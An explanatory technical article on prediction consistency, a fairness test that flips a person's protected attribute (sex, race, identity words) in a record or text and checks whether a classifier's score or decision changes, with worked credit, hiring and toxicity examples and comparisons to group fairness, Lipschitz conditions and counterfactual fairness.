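# Prediction consistency: testing a classifier by changing a person's group label

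## What the test asks and where it came from

Prediction consistency is a fairness test for classifiers, computer models that sort people into categories such as good and bad credit risks. The tester takes a person's record, changes the entry for sex, race or a similar characteristic, runs the model on both versions and compares the results. A model is perfectly consistent if the two results match for every person. The name comes from machine-learning research in 2020, but researchers first tried the idea earlier, on human employers.

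Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, trained a classifier on the German Credit Dataset, which holds the records of 1,000 loan applicants. One applicant, whom they call Alice, is a 22-year-old married woman who wants to borrow 1,567 marks for twelve months to buy a television. The classifier gives Alice an 88% probability of being a good credit risk, which is her **score**. To turn scores into **decisions** about whether to lend, a lender picks a **cutoff**, say 50%, and lends to everyone above it. The **outcome** is what the classifier is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower repays, and a lender learns it only later, if at all. The dataset lists Alice's outcome as good. Sex is the **protected attribute** in this example, meaning a characteristic on which unequal treatment is suspect, and the sex recorded in Alice's file is her **group label**.

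The test then scores Alice again as a man. Verma and Rubin used a logistic regression, a model that adds up a weight for each entry in the record and converts the total into a probability, so the second score can be calculated from the weights they print. The dataset keeps sex and marital status in a single field, where "married or divorced female" has a weight of −0.08 and "married male" a weight of −0.04. Changing only that entry from the first to the second raises Alice's score from 88% to about 88.4%, and she is approved either way. But the same change would take a woman with a score of 49.5% to 50.5%, which is over the cutoff, and turn a refusal into an approval. The direction of the effect also depends on which male entry the tester picks. "Divorced male" has a weight of −0.14, which lowers Alice's score to about 87.4%.

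Testing one applicant shows little about a model, so testers repeat the comparison over many records. They use **held-out data**, records not used to train the model, because these best represent future applicants. Verma and Rubin trained on nine tenths of their data and tested on the remaining tenth. The comparison doesn't require outcomes, because whether Alice repaid doesn't affect whether her two scores match.

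### Comparing groups and comparing individuals

Another way to look for unfairness in the same classifier is to compare rates between groups, as definitions of **group fairness** do. The simplest, statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group receive a positive decision. Verma and Rubin's classifier fails this test because, among married and divorced applicants, it predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. Other definitions also use outcomes, such as how often approved men and approved women repay.

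We can't tell much from a six-point gap about why the rates differ. Men in this dataset were also more likely to actually have good credit. When Verma and Rubin controlled for the amount requested, credit history, employment and age, the gap reversed, with rates of 46% for men and 49% for women. Neither pair of figures shows whether any particular woman would have got a different answer as a man.

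*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed **individual fairness**, the principle that two people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar classifications. The idea came partly from cases in which statistical parity holds but the treatment is still plainly unfair. For example, an employer might interview minority candidates in the right proportion but deliberately choose unqualified ones, and later cite their failure as a reason to stop inviting them.

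Treating similar people similarly requires a measure of how alike two people are for a given purpose, such as a loan. Dwork and colleagues count justifying such a measure among the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Prediction consistency avoids most of this work by comparing each person only with a copy of that person with a different group label. The only judgement about similarity the tester has to make is that the label should make no difference. Verma and Rubin show that this is a special case of the general principle. If the distance between two people is defined as zero when everything except gender matches, and as one otherwise, the general condition reduces to a comparison between a person and an otherwise identical person of the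 other sex.

The test therefore measures a very narrow form of individual fairness. It does not show how a lender treats two different women with nearly the same finances, and it does not guarantee equal approval rates for men and women. A lender who decides on income alone passes for every applicant, but will approve a smaller share of women wherever the women who apply earn less than the men. Proponents of group fairness object to such results because, as *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) reports, they think individual fairness may leave disparities between groups that seem unjust.

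An example from Dwork and colleagues shows why passing the test is not sufficient. Suppose the most talented students in one community go into science and engineering, while the most talented in another go into finance. An organisation that selects for economics and ignores which community candidates come from may hire equal proportions from both and still choose the wrong people from the first. The error comes from ignoring group membership. For the same reason, changing the group label on a candidate's file would not change the decision, so the organisation would pass the test perfectly.

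Researchers still dispute how far apart individual and group definitions of fairness are. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* presents a proof that Dwork and colleagues' condition is closely related to a criterion of group fairness. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, disputes the view that individual fairness is the correct definition of algorithmic fairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, adapt measures of individual unfairness to show how the harm falls across subgroups while keeping the evidence about each person.

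### From résumés to software

Social scientists tested whether changing a person's group would change human decisions long before anyone tested classifiers this way. In a correspondence test, they send employers written applications from fictitious people and vary the characteristic of interest. British researchers were doing this by 1970, although in some early studies the skills in the minority and majority applications did not fully match.

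The best-known example is an American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted to avoid a weakness of survey data. An employer sees more of an applicant than a researcher does, so when two workers who look alike in a survey fare differently, the cause may be something only the employer saw. Earlier studies had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but training couldn't make two people identical, and the actors knew what the study was for. Researchers who use invented résumés control everything the employer sees.

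In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, using names to signal race. They took distinctive names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American in the records but which many people did not associate with African-Americans. Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly chose one résumé in each pair to have an African-American-sounding name.

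Résumés with White-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%, or about one callback for every ten résumés in the first group and every fifteen in the second. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White-sounding name raised callbacks by about as much as eight more years of experience would. Better qualifications did not close the gap, since stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% under White-sounding names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% under African-American-sounding ones.

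Because the names were assigned at random, the difference in callbacks can only come from them. But no employer received the same résumé under two names, so the experiment yields only averages and cannot identify the applications on which an employer would have answered differently. In the results for individual advertisements, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, most of them by calling nobody, while 8.4% favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the African-American-sounding ones. Opposite preferences offset each other in a difference between average rates, which suggests that the averages hide some of the unequal treatment.

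A program keeps no record of an application it has processed unless someone builds that in, so a tester can run it on the same application twice. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) built on this in *Fairness Testing*, defining software as free of **causal discrimination** with respect to race if it gives the same output for any two individuals who differ only in race. They measure the amount of discrimination as the fraction of inputs for which changing race changes the output. "Causal" has its experimental meaning. The tester changes only one input, so any change in the output must come from that input. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because the test only compares the two outputs.

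Galhotra and colleagues argue for the definition with an imaginary loan program whose applicants are either green or purple. The program could refuse a purple applicant and approve an otherwise identical green one, then do the reverse with another pair, leaving the approval rates equal. Or it could approve 30% of purple applicants at random and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The rates would again be equal, even though savings help only green applicants. Comparing approval rates would miss the discrimination in both cases, but changing each applicant's color would reveal it.

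Galhotra and colleagues used "inputs" to mean every combination of entries that the software accepts, including combinations that few or no real applicants have. A year later, Verma and Rubin instead ran the comparison on the held-out records of the German dataset, generating for each applicant an otherwise identical person of the opposite gender. The idea was little known at the time. Their survey of some twenty fairness definitions lists just one Google Scholar citation for the source of causal discrimination as of January 2018.

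### The name, and another measure that shares it

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2020) introduced the word "consistency" to this line of work in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. Their starting example is an auditor who replaces the names of White applicants on a stack of résumés with names more common among African-Americans, then checks whether a screening system performs worse on the edited stack. They cite Bertrand and Mullainathan as the model for such an audit. Their own evaluation uses the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark of about 45,000 people, to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They measure what they call spouse consistency by making two copies of every record, one with "husband" and one with "wife". They measure gender and race consistency by making four copies, one for each combination of two genders and two races. The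 result is the share of pairs, or of sets of four, in which every copy gets the same classification. A higher number is better, unlike in the measure used by Galhotra and colleagues, which counts the cases that change.

The full name comes from *SENSEI*, a paper by two of the same researchers (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020). They tested classifiers that flag toxic comments online by replacing words for identity groups with alternatives, so that "Some people are gay" might become "Some people are straight". They defined prediction consistency as the portion of test comments for which the prediction is the same across all 50 variations. Later in the paper they also use the name for the spouse and the gender-and-race measures. In the comments, the group label is a word in the text and the writer need not belong to that group, whereas on a loan application the label describes the applicant.

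Requiring the same prediction for all 50 variations is a demanding standard, since a single disagreement makes the comment count as inconsistent. Yurochkin and Sun also tested models that guess a person's occupation from a short biography. The only variation there was swapping male and female pronouns, and they remark that this makes high consistency easier to reach. A prediction consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many variations were tested.

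They also describe the résumé experiment as measuring the same kind of thing, the probability that an employer's decision changes when the name does. This reading is generous, because Bertrand and Mullainathan measured the difference between two callback rates, which sets only a lower limit on that probability. If changing the names moves the callback rate by 3.2 percentage points, at least 3.2% of the decisions must change, and the true share is higher if some changes go the other way.

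"Consistency" without the word "prediction" may refer to a different measure. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) had already given that name to a comparison between a person's prediction and the predictions for that person's nearest neighbours, the people in the dataset with the most similar records. This measure doesn't change anyone's group label. The "consistency score" function in the software toolkit AIF360 still computes the neighbour measure, and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) also uses "consistency" in this sense.

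The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a lender approves every man and refuses every woman, and men's and women's records differ so much that everyone's nearest neighbours are of their own sex. Each applicant gets the same decision as their neighbours, so the neighbour measure is perfect. But changing the sex on any application reverses the decision, so prediction consistency is zero.

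## The condition for scores and for decisions

Write a person's score as s(x, a), where a is the group label and x stands for all the other entries in the record. A classifier is **exactly insensitive** to the group label if

s(x, a) = s(x, a′)

for every x and every pair of labels a and a′. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, call this functional blindness. A **blind model**, one that does not receive the label as an input, meets the condition automatically, and so does a model that receives the label but gives it no weight. Both kinds of model can still use **proxies**, inputs that carry information about the label, such as a postcode in a segregated city. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use "anti-classification" for a stricter standard, under which decisions do not explicitly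 use protected attributes or their proxies.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every x. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local fairness, which covers the region around particular records, from global fairness, which covers every record the model could receive. Testing a sample of record pairs can disprove the global condition, since one pair with different scores is enough, but cannot prove it. Ben-David and colleagues consider evidence about individuals useful because a person who has it could seek a remedy.

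A model that gives the label any weight fails the exact condition, however slight the effect. A version with a **tolerance** ε allows small differences:

|s(x, a) − s(x, a′)| ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the **score gap**. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes both the exact and the tolerant version, and *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) sets ε at 0.05, or five percentage points. If there are more than two labels, the score gap has to be within ε for every pair of labels, because two altered scores that are each within 0.05 of the original can be 0.10 apart.

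For decisions, the condition is that s(x, a) and s(x, a′) fall on the same side of the cutoff, regardless of the gap between them. With a cutoff of 0.5, a gap of 0.01 turned a refusal into an approval for the woman in the earlier example, who had a score of 0.495. Scores of 0.55 and 0.95 are 0.40 apart, but both lead to approval.

If a score is exactly insensitive to the group label, changing a person's label leaves their decision the same at any cutoff, provided everyone faces the same one. Benítez-Peña and colleagues illustrate how a decision-maker can equalise acceptance rates by giving each group its own cutoff, but this treats similar people differently. Anyone whose score lies between the two cutoffs would then get a different decision if their label changed, even if their score stayed the same.

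Matching decisions at one cutoff are weak evidence that the decisions would match at another. The score gap equals the share of cutoffs between 0 and 1 at which the person's decision would change with the group label. For the applicant with scores of 0.55 and 0.95, that share is 40%. A lender who may later raise the cutoff to 0.7 therefore has reason to check score gaps as well as decisions.

### A worked example

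Suppose a logistic regression gives the group label a coefficient of 0.4, so changing a person's label from 0 to 1 adds 0.4 to their total. This total is the **log-odds** of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds multiplies everyone's odds by about 1.49, but the change in probability depends on the person's starting probability.

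| Score with label 0 | Score with label 1 | Score gap | Ratio of scores | Different decision at a cutoff of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 1.48 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.272 | 0.072 | 1.36 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.550 | 0.100 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.777 | 0.077 | 1.11 | No |
| 0.98 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 1.01 | No |

The gap between the two scores is about 0.10 for scores near 0.5 and about 0.01 for a score of 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model fails the score condition for everyone whose score with label 0 is between about 0.12 and 0.83. The decision changes only for those who score between 0.40 and 0.50 with label 0, because the extra 0.4 lifts them over the cutoff. Among people who actually have label 1, those with scores between 0.50 and 0.60 would lose their approval if their label were changed to 0.

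How many decisions change therefore depends on where people's scores lie as well as on the coefficient. If nobody scores between 0.40 and 0.60, no decision changes. Suppose a bank uses the same model to look for fraud and investigates everyone with a score above 0.02. The label then changes the decision for people whose score with label 0 is between about 0.0135 and 0.02. That band is very narrow, but because fraud is rare, a large share of the bank's customers could be in it.

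### Probability, log-odds or ratio

A tolerance needs a unit, and the choice of unit affects which people count as treated differently. In log-odds, the label has the same effect, 0.4, on everyone in the example. That single number is convenient for comparing coefficients, but it doesn't show whose score changes enough to matter.

Differences in probability are the natural measure when the harm to a person grows in proportion to the difference. Ratios are more informative when the outcome is rare or when a price is proportional to the score. Suppose an insurer charges each driver in proportion to the predicted chance of a claim. Changing the label raises one driver's score from 0.02 to 0.03, which increases the premium by 50%. It raises another driver's score from 0.45 to 0.55, which increases the premium by 22%. With a tolerance of 0.05 in probability, the first case would pass and the second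 would fail, although the first driver faces the larger percentage increase.

For decades, regulators have compared groups using ratios. California adopted a "four-fifths rule" for employee selection in 1972, and federal guidelines followed in 1978 (Charpentier, 2022, *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*). The rule flags a selection procedure if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. It would flag rates of 2% and 3%, but not 50% and 55%.

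A simple ratio has the drawback of depending on which event the score describes. In the last row of the table, the chance of the outcome rises by a factor of only 1.01, but the chance that it doesn't happen falls from 0.02 to 0.0135, a factor of 1.48. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by taking the ratio for each possible result and using the logarithm of the largest. Their measure is 0.39 for the person with a score of 0.02 and 0.20 for the person with a score of 0.45, even though the second person's probability changes more.

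The difference in probability can never exceed this logarithmic measure, so a limit of 0.05 on the logarithmic measure also keeps the score gap below 0.05. A limit of 0.05 on the score gap does not limit the logarithmic measure in the same way, since scores of 0.001 and 0.050 are less than 0.05 apart but differ by a factor of fifty. For exact insensitivity, the choice of unit doesn't matter because a gap of zero is zero in every unit.

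### Insensitivity as a special case of individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues write their principle of treating similar people similarly as a **Lipschitz condition**, a limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes:

D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v) for every two people u and v.

Here d(u, v) is the distance between the two people. M(u) is the set of probabilities with which person u receives each possible result, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If the result is yes or no, and the two people's probabilities of a yes are s and s′, this works out as

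½(|s − s′| + |(1 − s) − (1 − s′)|) = |s − s′|,

which is the score gap.

In the special case that Verma and Rubin described, the distance between two records that differ only in the label, (x, a) and (x, a′), is zero. The condition then becomes |s(x, a) − s(x, a′)| ≤ 0, which is exact insensitivity. A metric is usually zero only between identical things, but Dwork and colleagues drop that requirement, so two different records may be at distance zero. Setting the distance to ε instead gives the version with a tolerance. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) gets a tolerance by keeping the distance as it is and adding a small constant to the right-hand side of the inequality.

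The general condition also covers people whose other entries differ, such as two women with nearly the same finances. If the distance between them is 0.01, their scores can differ by at most 0.01, whereas exact insensitivity sets no limit. The same is true of a woman and a man with slightly different incomes. Changing the label adds no distance, so their scores can differ by at most the distance due to their incomes.

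A fixed cutoff makes the general condition hard to satisfy, but not insensitivity. With a cutoff of 0.5, applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501 are certain to get opposite decisions, the largest possible difference, however alike they are. This is one reason for Dwork and colleagues to use randomised classifiers, whose probability of a yes decision can rise gradually with the score. Insensitivity only compares a person's record with the same record under a different group label, so an ordinary cutoff can satisfy it for everyone.

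Some definitions allow small differences in the other entries without requiring a full measure of similarity. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares people who have different group labels and may also differ slightly in other ways, such as by a few years of age. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) has an example in which race changes, income and age may each change by up to 5, and the classification must stay the same. If this has to hold for every possible record, the model can't use income at all, because any income can be reached from any other in steps of 5 and no step may change the decision. The example also sets a confidence level of 0.8.

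Setting the distance to zero assumes that people with the same entries in x are equally suitable whatever their group, and not everyone accepts this. Dwork and colleagues discuss a view behind affirmative action that a person's record may not reflect potential they lacked the resources to develop. On this view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest members of another group, even if their records are weaker. Dwork and colleagues note that some college admissions offices do this by adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. An admissions model built on this view would fail the insensitivity test by design.

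### Requiring correct predictions as well

A lender who refuses every application is exactly insensitive, because the condition never compares a prediction with the outcome. Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, add that comparison. Let y be the person's true outcome and f the classifier's prediction. A classifier is **accurately fair** to a person if, for every label a′,

D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K · d((x, a), (x, a′)),

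where K is a constant. For the unaltered record the distance on the right is zero, so the prediction must equal the outcome. For an altered record, the prediction may differ from the outcome by at most K times the distance between the two records. Since the original prediction equals the outcome, the altered prediction also lies within that limit of the original prediction. Accurate fairness therefore implies the Lipschitz condition for records that differ only in the group label. In the strictest version, which Li and colleagues call accurate parity, the predictions for all the records must equal y.

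One kind of failure is a "true biased" prediction, which is right for the original record but changes with the label. Another is a "false fair" prediction, which is wrong but the same under every label. The refusing lender's mistakes are all false fair. *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends the requirement so that predictions must also stay correct after small changes to other entries in the record.

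To test for accurate parity, the tester needs to know outcomes. The definition also uses one outcome for every version of the record, although nobody observed whether Alice would have repaid as a man. Accurate parity can also be impossible to satisfy for everyone. If a man and a woman have the same x, and he defaults while she repays, it requires the classifier to predict default under both labels for him and repayment under both for her.

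### Statistical parity and conditional independence

A model is insensitive if its output stays the same when someone changes the group label in a person's record. Statistical parity depends on the people the model scores, and for scores it means that the average is the same in every group. A model can have either property without the other.

The lender in the earlier example, who considers only income, might use a model that gives 0.8 to applicants with high incomes and 0.4 to the rest. If half of the men and a quarter of the women have high incomes, the average score is 0.6 for men and 0.5 for women. If the lender then adds 0.1 to every woman's score, both groups average 0.6 and statistical parity holds, but everyone has a score gap of 0.1.

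Dwork and colleagues show that an insensitive model's averages for the two groups can differ by at most the **Earthmover distance** between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. If the distance is zero between people with the same x and one between everyone else, the Earthmover distance is the share of one group that would have to change x. In the income example, a quarter of the women would have to move from low to high income, so an insensitive model's averages could differ by at most 0.25. If the two groups had the same mix of incomes, insensitivity would guarantee statistical parity.

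The names of these conditions can be confusing. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, write that a classifier satisfies statistical parity if its output stays the same when the protected features change and the others don't. This condition is exact insensitivity, which the income model above meets even though it fails statistical parity in the usual sense.

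A third condition, closer to insensitivity, is that the score is independent of group given x. This means that among people with the same x, scores have the same distribution in every group. Charpentier calls the version for decisions conditional statistical parity. Ritov and colleagues point out that exact insensitivity implies this independence. They use graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, to show how much conditioning can matter. In 1973, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had applied more often to departments that admitted few people. An analysis that took account of department found a small bias in favour of women.

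Independence given x does not imply insensitivity, because observed data can only reveal differences at values of x where both groups occur. Suppose every nurse in a lender's files is a woman. The model could give all male nurses a score of zero, and the files would not show it. A tester who can run the model would find the problem by changing the label on a nurse's record, although how much the score for such an unfamiliar record means depends on how the tester alters it. As x becomes more detailed, fewer people share the same value, so the comparison depends more on running the model.

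Detail in x can also make both conditions too easy to satisfy. Ritov and colleagues give the example of American insurers that charged more in mostly minority neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. If x includes the postcode, drivers are compared only with others in the same postcode, so any difference in price between neighbourhoods is assumed to be legitimate without being tested.

### Measuring slopes instead of gaps

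Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, propose a measure that doesn't need an altered record. **Prediction sensitivity** is the absolute value of the partial derivative of the score with respect to the group label, |∂s/∂a|. It measures how steeply the score changes with the label at the person's actual record. Software for training neural networks already calculates derivatives of this kind, so it is practical to compute the measure for every prediction a model makes. Maughan and Near suggest monitoring it and raising an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

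For the logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.4, the slope is 0.4 × s × (1 − s). This gives 0.099 at a score of 0.45 and 0.008 at a score of 0.02, close to the true gaps of 0.100 and 0.010. But a person's label changes from 0 to 1 all at once, and the slope at the starting point can differ greatly from the resulting gap in scores. For example, if the coefficient is 8 and a person's score is 0.018 with label 0, the score with label 1 is 0.982. The gap is 0.96, while the slope at the starting point is only 0.14. A decision tree's scores change in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, even if changing the label changes the score a great deal.

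Maughan and Near acknowledge that their measure is not an upper bound on the effect of changing the label, and that the measure could change sharply with small changes in other entries. They also warn against comparing slopes across models, because the scale depends on each model's design and weights. A low slope for the label also doesn't rule out the use of proxies for it. In a small neural network they trained on the Adult income data, the "relationship" field had the highest average sensitivity of any input, perhaps because it stood in for gender.

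Krishna and colleagues adapt the idea to text, which may have no field for the group label. They take a weighted average of the slopes for all the words in a passage. In one version, the weights come from a second model trained to predict gender from the text, so a word such as "volleyball" can count towards the average if it is associated with one gender in the data. They show that this average cannot exceed L if the classifier satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L. A low average at one record doesn't show that the classifier is insensitive, because slopes can miss a jump in its output.

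### Comparing a person with their neighbours

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's score with a weighted average of the scores of similar people. The difference is the person's residual:

rᵢ = sᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where the weights Pᵢⱼ add up to one and are larger for people who are more alike. This refines the older neighbour measure in AIF360, which uses a plain average over five neighbours by default. Zhao and Ng then report the share of people whose residual, ignoring its sign, exceeds a tolerance.

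If scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition for people within a distance τ of each other, meaning that any two such people's scores differ by at most c times the distance between them, no residual can exceed cτ. Small residuals do not guarantee the condition, because differences in opposite directions cancel. A person with a score of 0.5, one neighbour at 0 and another at 1 has a residual of zero, although their score differs from each neighbour's by 0.5. A person with no neighbours also has a residual of zero, because the average includes only their own score. A quarter of the test records in one small mortality dataset had no neighbours, compared with only 1.5% in Adult.

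A blind model gives the same score when only the label changes, but its residuals can be large if small differences in income or age change its scores a lot. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun designed a training method to keep predictions stable under changes such as swapping names. Zhao and Ng found that on the Adult data, this method left residuals above 0.005 for half of the test cases, compared with about 18% for models they trained to keep residuals small. A tolerance of 0.005 is only half a percentage point, so many of these differences would be too small to matter for most decisions.

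Zhao and Ng also tried a neighbour measure by Waller and colleagues that compares decisions instead of scores. On Adult, the two measures agreed only modestly about which people the model treated inconsistently. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years, their correlation was close to zero in many configurations.

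## Making the altered record

The condition s(x, a) = s(x, a′) requires the same output when the group label changes and x, the rest of the record, stays the same. This is often awkward with real records because some entries in x depend on the label. For example, if a record lists a woman as a wife and the tester changes only her sex to male, the record now describes a male wife. The tester can accept this, correct the other entry, or ask what else in the record would be different if the person had been a man. These choices produce different altered records, and a model can pass with one and fail with another.

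Take an invented applicant, Beth, a married woman who earns $27,000 a year. A lender uses a logistic regression to predict her probability of repaying a loan. The log-odds of repayment are

−3.1 + 0.2 (if the applicant is male) + 0.3 (if the "relationship" entry is "wife") + 0.1 × income in thousands of dollars.

For Beth this comes to −3.1 + 0.3 + 2.7 = −0.1, which gives a score of 0.475. The cutoff is 0.5, so the lender refuses her.

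### Changing the group label alone

The simplest alteration is to change "female" to "male" and leave every other entry the same. This shows whether the model responds directly to the entry for sex. In Beth's case, the change raises her log-odds by 0.2 and her score to 0.525, which turns the refusal into an approval.

This method needs no theory of how sex affects people's lives, and two testers who apply it to the same record will get the same answer. But as Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) point out in *FlipTest*, it misses a classifier's use of proxies for sex.

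The altered record may also be implausible. If no training record describes a male wife, the score for one is an extrapolation, and it depends heavily on the type of model. The lender's logistic regression adds a weight for "male", which it learned from men, to a weight for "wife", which it learned from women, although no data show that the two add up in this way. A decision tree might separate out the wives first. That branch would contain only women, so training would not split it by sex. Changing Beth's sex would then have no effect on her score, even though the same tree could treat unmarried men and women very differently.

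Extrapolation can therefore produce a score gap that no real applicant will experience, or hide a gap that many applicants do experience. Black and colleagues make this criticism of both label changes and methods based on causal models.

Some unfamiliar records are worth keeping, though. Yurochkin and colleagues search for altered records on which a model performs badly, and they note that the search can reach regions with no audit data and so reveal unequal treatment that the existing records would not show. The male nurse in the earlier example, for instance, is missing from the lender's files but could apply tomorrow. A record of a male wife would appear only if somebody filled in the form wrongly, so its score is little help in predicting the lender's future decisions.

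### Changing linked fields as well

A **linked field** is one that must change with the group label for the record to make sense. If the tester changes Beth's sex and also changes "wife" to "husband", but keeps her income fixed, she is compared with a married man who has the same finances. The change of sex adds 0.2 to her log-odds and the change to "husband" subtracts 0.3, so her score falls to 0.450 and the lender still refuses her. The model's decision for Beth is now consistent, although it failed the test when only the label changed.

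The Adult income data have the same pair of fields, but Yurochkin and colleagues' tests don't change both together. The spouse test swaps "husband" and "wife", apparently without changing the sex field to match, and the gender and race test still lists a wife as a wife after changing her gender to male.

On Beth's record, changing "wife" to "husband" alone lowers the score by 0.074, and changing sex alone raises it by 0.050. Changing both lowers it by 0.025. Testing each change separately can therefore give two effects that are both larger than any real pair of applicants would show. Separate tests can also understate the combined effect, because two small effects in the same direction add up. In their later paper, Yurochkin and Sun left one training method out of their Adult comparison because it needs altered records, and they said it was unclear how to define these for the Adult data.

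More recently, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, define a decision as discriminatory if it changes when the tester alters the protected attribute together with any entries that logically depend on it. In their example, changing sex from male to female also requires changing "husband" to "wife". They then use the pairs of original and altered records to learn readable rules describing the applicants for whom a program's decision depends on group.

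They note that with a neural network, nobody can verify that an altered record is valid. One version of their method therefore learns its rules only from the original records, each marked with whether the decision changed when the record was altered. This keeps odd combinations of entries out of the rules, but marking a record still requires running the network on its altered version.

### Swapping words in text

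A comment or a biography has no field for the group label, so testers swap words instead. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. The test measures how the score changes with the word, not how the model scores comments by gay and straight writers, which may contain neither word.

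Garg and colleagues' measure, **counterfactual token fairness**, begins with a list of identity terms. A token is a word or other unit of text that a model processes. For any two terms on the list, the tester replaces every occurrence of each with the other. A classifier meets the condition if the score gap between every comment and each of its altered versions is within the tolerance. To measure how far a classifier falls short, Garg and colleagues average the score gap over all the altered versions of a comment, and then over all the comments that contain at least one of the terms. They used 50 terms, 47 single words and three two-word phrases, which Yurochkin and Sun later adopted.

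Because this average covers many terms, it can be small even when the classifier treats one group much more harshly. Suppose a comment has 49 altered versions, of which 48 get the original score and one gets a score 0.96 higher. The average gap is only about 0.02, but if that one version crosses the cutoff, prediction consistency counts the whole comment as a failure.

Another problem with word swaps is that the two scores sometimes ought to differ, which is rarely true for loan applications. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, and warn that requiring equal predictions for them could harm the more vulnerable group. They analyse comments that human raters judged non-toxic separately from the toxic ones, and concentrate on the non-toxic ones because most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless.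 But if a comment is toxic only because it attacks one group with a stereotype, most swaps will remove the attack, and the score should fall. The drawback of this approach is that the tester needs the raters' judgements, which are the outcomes in this task.

They also tested simple sentences built from templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE", in which the adjective determines whether the sentence is toxic. These sentences avoid asymmetric pairs by design, but few people write comments like that.

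Words in a text can be linked too. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which differ in two places. Swapping only the identity word produces "Jews go to church", which is grammatical but odd in the same way as a male wife. When Yurochkin and Sun swapped the pronouns in biographies, any other clue to gender, such as a place on a women's football team, would have stayed unchanged.

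### Recomputing what the attribute influenced

The word "husband" depends on sex by definition. Other entries depend on a protected attribute because of how people live. Akash and colleagues give the example of a hiring program that other researchers wrote along with a simulated population. The program hires anyone whose college rank is 5 or lower (lower ranks are better), and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. It does not use ethnicity as an input, but in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to a person's college rank.

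An applicant from outside that group with a rank of 16 and 13 years of experience has a difference of −3, so the program hires this person. As a member of the group, the same applicant would have a rank of 21 and a difference of −8, and the program would reject them. When Akash and colleagues altered 30,000 simulated applicants in this way, 2,250 decisions (7.5%) changed, whereas changing ethnicity alone would have changed none.

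Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a general definition. A model is **counterfactually fair** to a person if the distribution of its possible predictions would be the same had the person's protected attributes been different and everything those attributes caused changed accordingly. Applying the definition requires a **causal graph**, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and an equation for each effect.

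Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, work through a case inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumed equation is

income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U,

where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and U stands for everything else that affects income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The calculation has three steps:

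1. Work out Bob's U from his record: 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Change N from 1 to 0.
3. Recompute his income with the same U: 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The model treats Bob fairly if it gives an immigrant with an income of 0.7 the same low probability of fraud that it gives Bob. U stays fixed because it represents the characteristics Bob would have in either group.

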